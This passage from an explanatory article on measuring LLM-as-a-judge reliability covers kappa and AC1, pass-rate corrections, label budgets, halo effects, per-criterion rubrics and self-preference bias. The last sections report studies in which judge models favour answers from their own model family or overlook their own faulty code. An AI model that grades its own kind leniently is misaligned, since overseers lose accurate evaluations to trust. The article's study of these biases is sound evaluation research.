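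The statistician Kilem Gwet developed another measure, AC1, for cases in which raters agree on nearly everything and kappa is still low. It uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement as

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where π is the average of the two raters' pass rates. In the example, π is 0.92 and chance agreement is only 0.15, so AC1 is much higher than kappa. The table compares the lenient judge with the program that passes everything.

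| Measure | Lenient judge | Passing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.25 | -0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.5% | 50.0% |

Like plain agreement, AC1 gives a higher score to the program that reads nothing than to the judge. AC1 corrects for chance, so a team that chose it would be following Google's advice, but could still miss the leniency that the advice is meant to reveal.

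The most useful figures for a PASS or FAIL judge are its two error rates and the share of bad answers in the test set. Kappa and alpha are better suited to comparing human reviewers with one another, where neither person's verdict is treated as the correct answer.

### Why 85 percent agreement became a kappa of 0.48

In the experiment by Norman and colleagues, the 21 judges agreed with the experts on 79 to 85 percent of the MT-Bench comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers call this gap "kappa deflation" and say that 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which is about one-third because there are three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie).

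That explanation doesn't produce their kappa of 0.48. With chance agreement of one-third, 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, and with two equally common labels it gives 0.70. Chance agreement would have to be about 71 percent to give 0.48.

The more likely reason is that the two figures cover different items. When Norman and colleagues calculate agreement, they leave out every comparison that the human expert called a tie, but their kappa appears to include ties. In Soumik's MT-Bench sample, 24 percent of human verdicts were ties, compared with 3 or 4 percent of verdicts from most judges. If a judge matches the experts on 85 percent of the comparisons the experts didn't call ties and on almost none of the ties, it agrees with them on about 65 percent overall. With those tie rates, its kappa is about 0.45, close to what Norman and colleagues found. By this estimate, about half the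 gap between agreement and kappa comes from including ties and half from correcting for chance.

RewardBench supports this reading because its human labels include no ties. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with those labels 94.3 percent of the time. If the two labels are equally common, that should give a kappa of about 0.89, and the actual kappa was 0.88. The advice to distrust a bare "85 percent agreement" still holds for MT-Bench, but partly because that figure leaves out the comparisons on which judges do worst.

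The ranking of the judges also depended on the test set. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between test sets. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places in the full results table, from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, though the paper's summary gives the largest shift as 14. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Norman and colleagues say that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three on every test set, but their table shows Claude fourth on RewardBench, by a tiny margin.

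Part of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, the kappas of neighbouring judges differed by less than 0.01 on average, while the standard error of a kappa from 2,391 comparisons is roughly 0.016. The kappas on JudgeBench ranged much more widely, from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama's score of 0.28 is a clear failure. The two collections also test different skills. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 matched expert preferences almost equally well on MT-Bench, but their kappas for correctness on JudgeBench were 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61. A shop that wants to catch wrong refund advice would learn more from JudgeBench, and more still from its own labelled replies.

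### Correcting the pass rate

A judge with known error rates can still give a usable estimate of how many replies are good. Solving the equation from the Singapore study's regression for the share of good replies gives

$$\text{true pass rate} = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} + TNR - 1}{TPR + TNR - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges. The lenient judge passes 93.9 percent of the shop's replies, so the corrected figure is

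$$\frac{0.939 + 0.25 - 1}{0.96 + 0.25 - 1} = \frac{0.189}{0.21} = 0.90$$

which matches the staff's labels. The real use comes later, when the judge marks thousands of new replies that nobody has labelled.

The denominator is J, and a small J makes the estimate noisy. Dividing by 0.21 multiplies every error in the numerator by almost five. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

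$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,TNR(1-TNR)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,TPR(1-TPR)}{m_1}\right]$$

where *p* is the observed pass rate on *n* new replies, θ is the corrected rate, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good replies. If the shop measures the judge on its 1,000 labelled replies and then runs it on 10,000 new ones, the corrected rate of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The staff's 1,000 labels on their own, if they come from a random sample, give the same 90 percent with a margin of about 2 points. For this purpose, the lenient judge is worse than no judge. With the better judge, which rejects 90 percent of bad replies, the margin falls to about 1.7 points.

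*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena. None gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier task. If a judge's two rates are equal, the paper's formula implies that both must be above about 85 percent for the judge to help, even in the most favourable case.

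Prediction-powered inference is a less noisy method. In the basic version, the team measures how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the human pass rate on the labelled replies, here 3.9 points, and subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the new replies. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight the more weakly they correlate with the human labels, and uses only the human labels if the judge is useless.

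*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on three sets of 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and their J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The Rogan-Gladen correction gave 90 percent confidence intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are almost useless for estimating a win rate between 0 and 100 percent. The intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. But the usual formula gives an interval about 25 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so these judges seem to have added little or nothing.

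The older correction, the Rogan-Gladen formula, has an advantage when the mix of replies changes. If the shop improves its chatbot until 95 percent of replies are good, the lenient judge passes 94.95 percent of all replies. Subtracting the old 3.9 points gives an estimate of 91 percent, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 95 percent. PPI++ is therefore better when the labels come from a random sample of current replies, and the older formula is better when the labels come from an earlier period and the judge's error rates haven't changed.

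That last condition often fails when a team compares models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The correction's 95 percent interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so the wrong result looked certain. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. Fiedler advises teams to measure J for each model and to make weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

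Very rare outcomes are hard to measure even with a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected the verdicts of a judge that decided whether comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar, across 65,704 pairs. On labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so it wrongly matches about 3.2 percent of dissimilar pairs. When it reports a lower match rate than that, the correction formula gives a negative number, which the paper sets to zero. Similarly, a shop whose judge rejects 4 percent of good replies can't use this formula to tell a failure rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.3 percent without a very large number of labels.

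### When reviewers disagree

The comparisons so far have treated the staff's labels as the truth, but reviewers make mistakes and read rubrics differently, which limits how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose two staff members each mislabel 5 percent of the 1,000 replies at random. Their kappa with each other would be about 0.61, and even a perfect judge would have a kappa of only 0.76 with either of them.

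Label errors distort the true negative rate even more. One of these staff members would mark 140 replies as bad, of which 95 really are bad and 45 are good. The perfect judge would reject only the 95, so it would appear to miss a third of the bad replies. A team that finds a low true negative rate should therefore have a second person check the replies labelled bad before blaming the judge.

Several studies from 2026 compare judges' agreement with people to the agreement between people, and find that the judges come close. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used a judge to look for undesirable behaviour in chatbot replies. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and annotators and 0.76 between annotators. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when users disagree with them. For one of its coding tasks, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and annotators and 0.54 between annotators.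 These low values suggest that the categories were hard for both people and the model to apply.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) had a judge decide whether models held their position or gave in when challenged. The kappa between two human reviewers was only 0.395, while the judge's kappa with them was 0.405 to 0.469. The paper concludes that most of the errors come from ambiguous labels near the boundary between the categories. That is plausible, but only 30 items had two human labels, so the margin of error for a kappa is roughly ±0.3. This is too wide to show that the judge is as good as a person.

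A judge also has an easier target when it is compared with a consensus, because pooling several labels removes some individual mistakes. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 between its judge and the combined labels of five experts on whether an answer relied on memorised knowledge. Pairs of experts had kappas of 0.62 to 0.88. The paper also makes the fairer comparison between the judge and each expert separately, with kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 across its three scores.

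A judge that agrees with human reviewers as well as they agree with each other still isn't interchangeable with a person. Two reviewers with a kappa of 0.6 may each make scattered mistakes, while a judge with the same kappa may pass every reply that gets return postage wrong. A team can find such patterns by reading the disagreements, but not from kappa alone.

### How many labels a team needs

The number of bad replies in the labelled set matters more than the set's total size. Google's course recommends 30 to 50 labelled examples. If 50 were drawn at random from the shop's traffic, with 10 percent bad, about five would be bad, and each would move the true negative rate by 20 points. With 100 bad replies, the margin of error is at most about 10 points either way. Finding that many takes about 1,000 random replies if 10 percent are bad and 10,000 if 1 percent are.

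The shop could save work by labelling every reply the judge rejects and only a sample of those it passes, but it would then have to weight the sample. In the worked example, the 61 rejected replies include 25 bad ones, and a tenth of the passed replies would include seven or eight more. Without weighting, the judge would seem to reject 77 percent of the bad replies when it actually rejects 25 percent.

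Other estimates of how many labels are needed vary with their purpose. In simulations by Collot and colleagues, labels beyond the first 1,000 to 2,000 did little to improve the choice of judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an example in which about 200 labels are enough for a corrected pass rate with a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That example is unusually favourable because the observed pass rate, 30 percent, is what the judge would report if every answer were bad. If two-thirds of the answers were good, the same judge would need about 540 labels, split evenly between good and bad answers. The paper suggests starting with ten labels of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

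Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, try to get more from a small number of labels by choosing which answers people should review. Their method has four steps:

1. The judge and several other language models score every answer.
2. The software calculates how closely the judge agrees with the other models over the whole set.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that the team can afford to label, and picks the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to that overall figure.
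4. People label that subset, and the team uses it to estimate how well the judge agrees with them.

The idea is that a subset of items that accurately reflects how much models agree with each other will probably also reflect how much the judge agrees with humans. The researchers tested this with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, labelling between 5 and 50 items. The average error was 18.7 percent lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5 percent fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. For medical texts, 25 labels chosen this way were as accurate as 50 chosen at random, which saved $1,041.67 at an expert rate of $500 an hour.

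The gain is an average that a single team can't count on. The method beat random selection in only 53.8 percent of individual trials, and in about half of those with 50 labels. Unell and colleagues tested it on alpha and several correlation measures but not on kappa or error rates, and alpha improved by only 9.1 percent. The method also doesn't select for failures. If the shop has few bad replies, a representative subset of 50 will also have few, so the shop still can't measure the true negative rate.

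### Separating bias from noise

Low agreement can mean that a judge is erratic or that it is consistently stricter than human reviewers, and these problems need different remedies. If the reviewers score four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, their scores never agree. But the judge ranks the replies in the same order as the reviewers, and adding one point to each of its scores would make them match.

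Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a statistical model to tell these cases apart. Magda Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score as the result of several influences that add up on a hidden scale:

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + \beta_{\text{grader, item}}$$

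β₀ is the overall average. The other terms stand for how generous the grader is, how good the model that wrote the answer is, how easy the question is, and whether this grader treats this question differently from the others. Estimated cut-off points then turn φ into a score, such as a whole number from 1 to 10. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each influence instead of a single estimate, which is useful when a team has few labels. With several reviewers, it can estimate how strict each one is while using the group's average to steady the estimates for people who graded only a few answers.

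In the paper's example, most of the disagreement between people and LLM judges came from a constant difference in strictness. Alpha is below zero, which looks like complete disagreement, but the fitted model shows that the people gave consistently higher scores, while the terms for particular combinations of grader and question are close to zero. When the researchers used the model to simulate scores without the difference in strictness, alpha rose substantially. A team could reduce this difference by revising the prompt or moving the pass mark.

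All the data in these examples are simulated, so they show how the method works but not how often real judges differ from people in this way. Moving the pass mark for the shop's lenient judge would help only if the judge gave numerical scores and tended to score bad replies lower than good ones. If it missed the postage error, it would score the kettle reply as high as a correct one, and no pass mark could separate them.

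## Scoring one criterion at a time

In the third part of its audit, Google recommends decomposed prompting. Each criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, gets its own evaluator. According to Lagonsin, this is meant to counter a halo effect, in which clear formatting or polished writing influences the scores for unrelated criteria.

### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men. Officers who thought well of a soldier overall tended to rate his physique, intelligence and character highly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites a later definition of the effect as the influence of an overall impression on ratings of individual attributes, even when there is enough evidence to rate each one separately. The effect also works in reverse, when one bad quality lowers all the ratings.

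A judge that scores accuracy, tone and clarity together might give the kettle reply 4 out of 5 for accuracy, despite its wrong postage advice, because the reply is warm and otherwise so good. This halo effect differs from style bias, which makes a judge prefer polished answers overall, because it makes the accuracy score itself depend partly on polish.

Similar scores on different criteria can occur without a halo, since careful writers tend to get both their facts and their grammar right. In the essay-scoring study described earlier, Sunkavalli therefore subtracted from the scores what the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of each criterion would predict. Without a halo, the remainders should have been largely uncorrelated across criteria, but their average correlation for the 12 judges was 0.26. Trained human raters show halo too. On the same English essays, no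 judge had a stronger halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters, though the study treats the comparison as unresolved.

### Damaging one quality at a time

Researchers can get more direct evidence by damaging only one quality of a text and seeing which scores fall. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, did this with 1,000 texts, including summaries of news articles and conversations. GPT-4 produced 18 altered versions of each, for example by misspelling words or contradicting the source. GPT-3.5 then scored the originals and altered versions on 11 criteria, with a separate prompt for each criterion. For a sample of the texts, human annotators checked which criteria each alteration should affect. The table shows how many points the scores fell on average.

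| Alteration | Grammar | Coherence | Freedom from contradictions | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Contradicted fact | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Deleted sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Spelling mistakes lowered a summary's score for not contradicting its source by 1.22 points, although they don't create contradictions. This is the halo that Google describes, with the quality of the writing affecting a score for accuracy. The reverse effect was stronger, as contradicting the source lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points even though the new sentences were grammatical. Removing a sentence also barely changed GPT-3.5's scores, even for informativeness. GPT-4 detected damage better but changed unrelated scores more.

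Both models are old, but the results raise a problem for Google's remedy, because the scores affected one another even though each criterion had its own prompt. Telling the judges to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Even with the criterion left blank, scores still varied with grammar and contradictions, which suggests that the scores partly reflected general quality whatever the prompt asked for.

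### Splitting the kettle rubric

Suppose the shop asks one judge whether the kettle reply is good overall, considering accuracy, next steps, tone and clarity. The judge might write that the reply apologises, confirms the refund and explains what to do, and then return PASS. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge missed the postage error or detected it but gave more weight to the reply's strengths.

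To decompose the prompt, the shop takes four steps:

1. It splits the rubric into criteria that can each be settled with one question.
2. It writes a separate prompt for each criterion, with its own definitions of PASS and FAIL. The prompt can also rule out other criteria, as Google's brand-fit prompt does with toxicity.
3. It gives each judge only the evidence that its criterion requires.
4. It combines the verdicts by a rule chosen in advance.

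For the kettle reply, the results might look like this.

| Criterion | Evidence given to the judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Returns policy, purchase date, factual statements from the reply | FAIL: the shop pays return postage, not the customer |
| Next step | Customer's message, reply | PASS |
| Tone | Customer's message, reply | PASS |
| Clarity | Reply | PASS |

The accuracy judge receives a list of statements such as "The customer pays for return postage" instead of the full reply. An apology or a tidy layout therefore can't affect its judgment, which addresses the weakness in Hu and colleagues' separate prompts. However, the step that extracts the statements may miss one.

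*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) offers some support for this approach. It added increasing amounts of factual error to answers and compared LLM judges with other methods, including one that splits an answer into sentences and classifies each. The results suggest that LLM judges detect these errors less reliably than more explicit methods.

### Combining the verdicts

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source tool that sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call and then calculates a weighted average. When all the weights are positive, the formula is

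$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *v* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and *w* is the weight of the criterion. The tool also accepts negative weights, which subtract points for specified faults.

The choice of rule can determine whether the kettle reply goes out. The table compares the kettle reply with a curt one that is correct and clear but fails on tone.

| Rule | Kettle reply | Curt, correct reply |
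|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy counts three times | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Every criterion must pass | Fail | Fail |
| Accuracy must pass, then average the rest | Fail | 0.67 |

With equal weights, a wrong refund instruction lowers the total score no more than a brusque tone does. A majority vote has the same weakness. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) has the judge choose the better of two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins the most criteria wins overall. This makes it harder for one stylistic feature to decide the result, but a false answer can still win by being more relevant, deeper and clearer.

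Requiring a reply to pass every criterion avoids that problem but causes more false alarms. If each judge passes 96 percent of good replies and the judges' errors are independent, four judges will all pass only about 85 percent of good replies, and ten judges about 66 percent. For the shop, the best rule is probably to require a pass on accuracy and average the less serious criteria.

When a judge combines the criteria into one verdict, users can't see how much weight it gave each one. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges gave an overall preference and a preference on each of five criteria, including correctness, safety and style. The models' style scores tracked their overall scores almost perfectly. Nobody had told the judges to give style that much weight, though it may not have caused the overall verdicts, because the criteria can be related.

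Someone still has to choose the weights. In one benchmark that Rao and Callison-Burch used, AI researchers had weighted each criterion from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding). For a set of chemistry exams, they estimated the weights from the teaching assistants' total marks, and for three of the four questions these weights explained at least 98.5 percent of the variation in marks. The shop could do the same with overall grades from its staff. But if the staff are also impressed by polish, the estimated weights will reward it.

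### Less halo, similar accuracy

Sunkavalli tested scoring each criterion in a separate call on six of the cheaper judges. The median halo correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Part of the drop may have come from chance, since random variation within one call can shift all its scores together, while separate calls vary independently. A smaller halo also doesn't guarantee scores closer to human ones.

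The most detailed comparison of accuracy found little difference. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-labelled material, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. Each judge checked 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. That gave 27 comparisons of accuracy:

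- In 16, the two methods were equally accurate to within 5 percentage points.
- Seven were inconclusive.
- Two favoured separate calls, by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on assistant replies.
- Two favoured the whole rubric, by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini, both on the essays.

Only the essay results remained significant in the main test after a correction for the number of comparisons. With separate calls, Luna matched the human grade on 14 percent of the essay items and Gemini on 30 percent, largely because both marked too harshly. Giving them the whole rubric made them somewhat less harsh, so their gains may be weak evidence of how well they told the criteria apart.

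Even when the judges got the whole rubric in one call, they had to give a verdict and an explanation for each criterion. The experiment therefore compares giving each criterion its own call with asking for separate verdicts in a single call. It doesn't test a single overall verdict like the one that passed the kettle reply. Most of the benefit may come from asking for separate verdicts, with separate calls adding little.

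Other studies favour scoring criteria separately, at least for some judges. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges on tasks that involve images, found that combining the criteria in one call affected models differently, with GPT-4o doing clearly worse on every measure. In a test with GLM-4-Plus, *RPC-Bench* (2026) found that scoring each criterion separately limited how much an odd score on one affected the others. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) used four separate prompts to judge how relevant texts were to a search and did at least as well as an established method, though its judges were more lenient than people. The earlier finding that long lists of rules make judges more lenient also favours separate scoring.

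A checklist splits a rubric further, into yes-or-no questions such as "Does the letter have approximately 250 words?" *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judge models with checklists generated in six ways. It also tested using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when judges compared pairs of answers, but in none when they scored single answers from 1 to 5.

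Checklists can also contain questions that reduce agreement with people. In the pairwise data, when a checklist lowered agreement, removing a single question brought the judge closer to the human verdict in 42 percent of cases. But the researchers read a sample of these questions and considered more than 85 percent usable. The human reviewers may have overlooked those points or given them little weight, so lower agreement doesn't always mean a checklist is bad.

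### Costs, overlaps and missing facts

In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of the two methods, scoring each criterion separately required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Luna's cost rose from $1.01 to $1.84. Much of the cost comes from the reasoning and explanations that the judge has to produce for each criterion either way. Some providers also charge less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier prompt. In this experiment the criterion came before the answer, so the judges' providers mostly charged full price for the answer each time. Putting the policy and the reply first and the criterion last could lower the cost further, though a team should check that the new order doesn't change the verdicts.

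Overlapping criteria are harder to deal with. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, defines criteria as mutually independent units, but real ones often aren't. As its next step, the kettle reply tells the customer to send the kettle back at their own expense. A next-step judge that has been given the policy may mark this step wrong, as the accuracy judge does, so one error counts twice. The shop can avoid this by having the next-step judge check only whether the reply gives a next step, and leaving its correctness to the accuracy judge. Some faults aren't covered by any criterion. A reply can be accurate in every statement and still mislead the customer by leaving something out, so the shop may want a separate check for omissions.

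A judge given only one criterion may also fail to apply it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion for 1,000 health conversations while keeping the answer the same. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it reversed for only 16.8 percent of Gemma's answers and 32.2 percent of LLaMA's. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, though the researchers checked them by hand.

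LLM judges can also miss small changes in meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven judges responded to harmless edits and to edits that changed what a text claimed. The judges scored 0.945 for ignoring the harmless edits but only 0.319 for responding to the others. They often noticed when an edit made a claim cover more cases, but mostly missed it when an edit made a claim more definite. An accuracy judge with this weakness might pass a reply that promises a refund when the policy says only that the shop may give one.

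Splitting can't make up for a weak model either. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Autorubric on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, some of them false but naturally written. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference labels on about 60 percent of all criteria, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B matched them on 19 percent. Gemini reached 87 percent on accuracy alone in a separate run.

Even a separate accuracy judge can't check the postage without the returns policy. Autorubric lets a judge answer that it can't assess a criterion, which is better than forcing it to guess, but most of the experiments dropped that criterion from the average by default. The kettle reply would then score a perfect 1.0, because it passes on next step, tone and clarity. When the judge can't assess a criterion as important as accuracy, the shop should hold the reply until a member of staff has checked it.

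## Preference for a judge's own model family

Google warns that judges may overrate text written by themselves or by models of the same family. A firm like the online shop may well get its chatbot and its judge from one developer because it already has an account there, so the judge may overrate the chatbot's answers. Splitting the rubric among several evaluators doesn't help if they are all the same model, because they share the same preferences.

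Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answers can be better than the alternatives. A strong model writes better answers than most of its rivals, so even a fair judge built on that model should pick its answers more often.

### Separating favouritism from quality

Suppose developers A and B each supply a chatbot and a judge. Both judges compare the two chatbots' replies to the same 100 customers.

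| Judge | Prefers chatbot A | Prefers chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70 | 30 |
| Judge B | 60 | 40 |

Judge A seems heavily biased towards its own developer, while judge B seems to mark its own side down. But both judges consider chatbot A better. It is more informative to keep the replies fixed and change the judge. Chatbot A wins 70 comparisons with judge A and 60 with judge B, and chatbot B wins 40 with judge B and 30 with judge A, so each chatbot gains 10 points from a related judge. For *J* judges, the calculation is

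$$b_j = s_{jj} - \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} s_{kj}$$

where *s* with the subscript *kj* is the score that judge *k* gives to the answers of model *j*.

Finding out which judge is more biased requires human labels. If the shop's staff prefer chatbot A for 68 of the customers, judge A's bias toward its own side is only 2 points and judge B's is 8. Without those labels, judge A could just as easily be the more biased one.

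The choice of comparison matters in real data too. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 pairwise verdicts from four older families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. Qwen 2.5 wrote the best answers and Yi 1.5 the worst, so comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen seem strongly biased, at 16.0 percentage points, and Yi unbiased, at -0.4. With the answers held fixed, both families gained 7.6 points from a related judge, Gemma 2 gained 8.4 and Llama 3.1 gained 3.4. Adjusting for human verdicts on 248 of the pairs barely changed the estimated effect, although the two reviewers agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labelled.

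Another way to separate bias from quality is to use answers that a program can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked only at requirements that an answer had failed, such as a test of its code. For each judge, they divided the share of its own failures that it wrongly passed by the share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passed. A judge that passes 30 percent of its own failures and 20 percent of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. On coding problems, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks because 97 percent of its verdicts on code were right, and when a judge rarely makes a mistake, a few extra ones can produce a huge ratio. For example, a judge that passed 2 percent of its own failures and 0.1 percent of unrelated models'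 failures would also have a ratio of 20.

A program can show that a judge passed its own faulty code, but not why. A model probably would not have written a bug it could see, so it tends to overlook the same bugs when it judges its own code. To control for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge's verdict on its own wrong answer with its verdict on another model's wrong answer to the same question, each time against the same better answer.

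On 20 mathematics problems, for example, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54 percent probability of being better than the alternative. It gave other models' wrong answers about 34 percent, so only about 20 points depended on which model wrote the answer. In reruns of four earlier studies, this control removed an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant.

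### Recognising one's own text

The best-known account of self-preference is the 2024 paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng. They found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own news summaries from those written by people or other models more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, the models' preference for their own summaries grew in proportion. The researchers took this as evidence that recognition contributes to the preference.

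A reader commenting on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a simpler explanation for this preference. A judge evaluates an answer by implicitly answering the question itself and comparing the two answers. Two copies of one model agree more often than two different models do, so the judge marks its own model's answers correct more often, even if it doesn't recognise them as its own.

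Roytburg and colleagues reran the summary experiment with their control and found no self-preference. GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own inferior ones by 18 points on one collection and 23 on another. But they used GPT-5, which comes from the same developer as GPT-4, to decide which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 favours models from its own family, the GPT-4 summaries it still judged inferior may have been especially weak, and GPT-4 would have been right to rate them low.

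Familiarity is another possible cause, because a language model tends to assign higher probabilities to text in its own style. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges on average assigned each token in a related model's answer about twice the probability of a token in an unrelated model's answer. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since related models may also have similar criteria for a good answer.

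In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference with writing style removed. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then judged the selections without seeing any prose. The selections differed enough that a simple program could identify the model behind half of them, compared with 10 percent by chance. But self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. This is good evidence that models don't generally favor their own choices, but it doesn't rule out a preference based on wording.

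### Are more capable judges fairer?

Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every model's answers to 100 requests from 0 to 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with others whose scores were within 0.25 points, in both orders. The measure of bias is

$$\beta = \rho - \rho_0$$

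where ρ is how often the judge picks its own answer in both orders, and ρ₀ is how often it picks a designated answer in both orders when other models wrote the two answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4 percent, which gives a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias in the other direction, at -0.229, because it picked its own answer in only 19.3 percent of pairs against a baseline of 42.2 percent. Eight models favoured themselves, nine marked themselves down and three were close to neutral.

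The paper's figures show that capability doesn't guarantee fairness, but they don't support its stronger conclusion that greater capability often goes with greater self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) also said that smarter models may be more biased judges. Thirteen of the 20 models could reliably pick the better of two answers that differed clearly in quality. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four marked themselves down by more than that, and three fell in between. Across all 20 models, the correlation between this ability and self-preference works out at about 0.17, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The measure of ability is also doubtful. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, chose the better answer only about half the time, probably because the prompt made them reply with a single letter.

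The pairs may not be equal in quality either. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the gap that Yang and colleagues allowed between answers they treated as equal. Subtracting the baseline corrects for judges that change their verdict with the order of the answers. Yang and colleagues say it also removes general preferences for style or length, but if a judge likes long answers and also writes them, that preference still counts as self-preference.

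Roytburg and colleagues provide stronger evidence that capability can make the problem worse. The table shows their results for five sizes of Qwen 2.5 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The last column shows the preference left after subtracting the judge's preference for other models' wrong answers.

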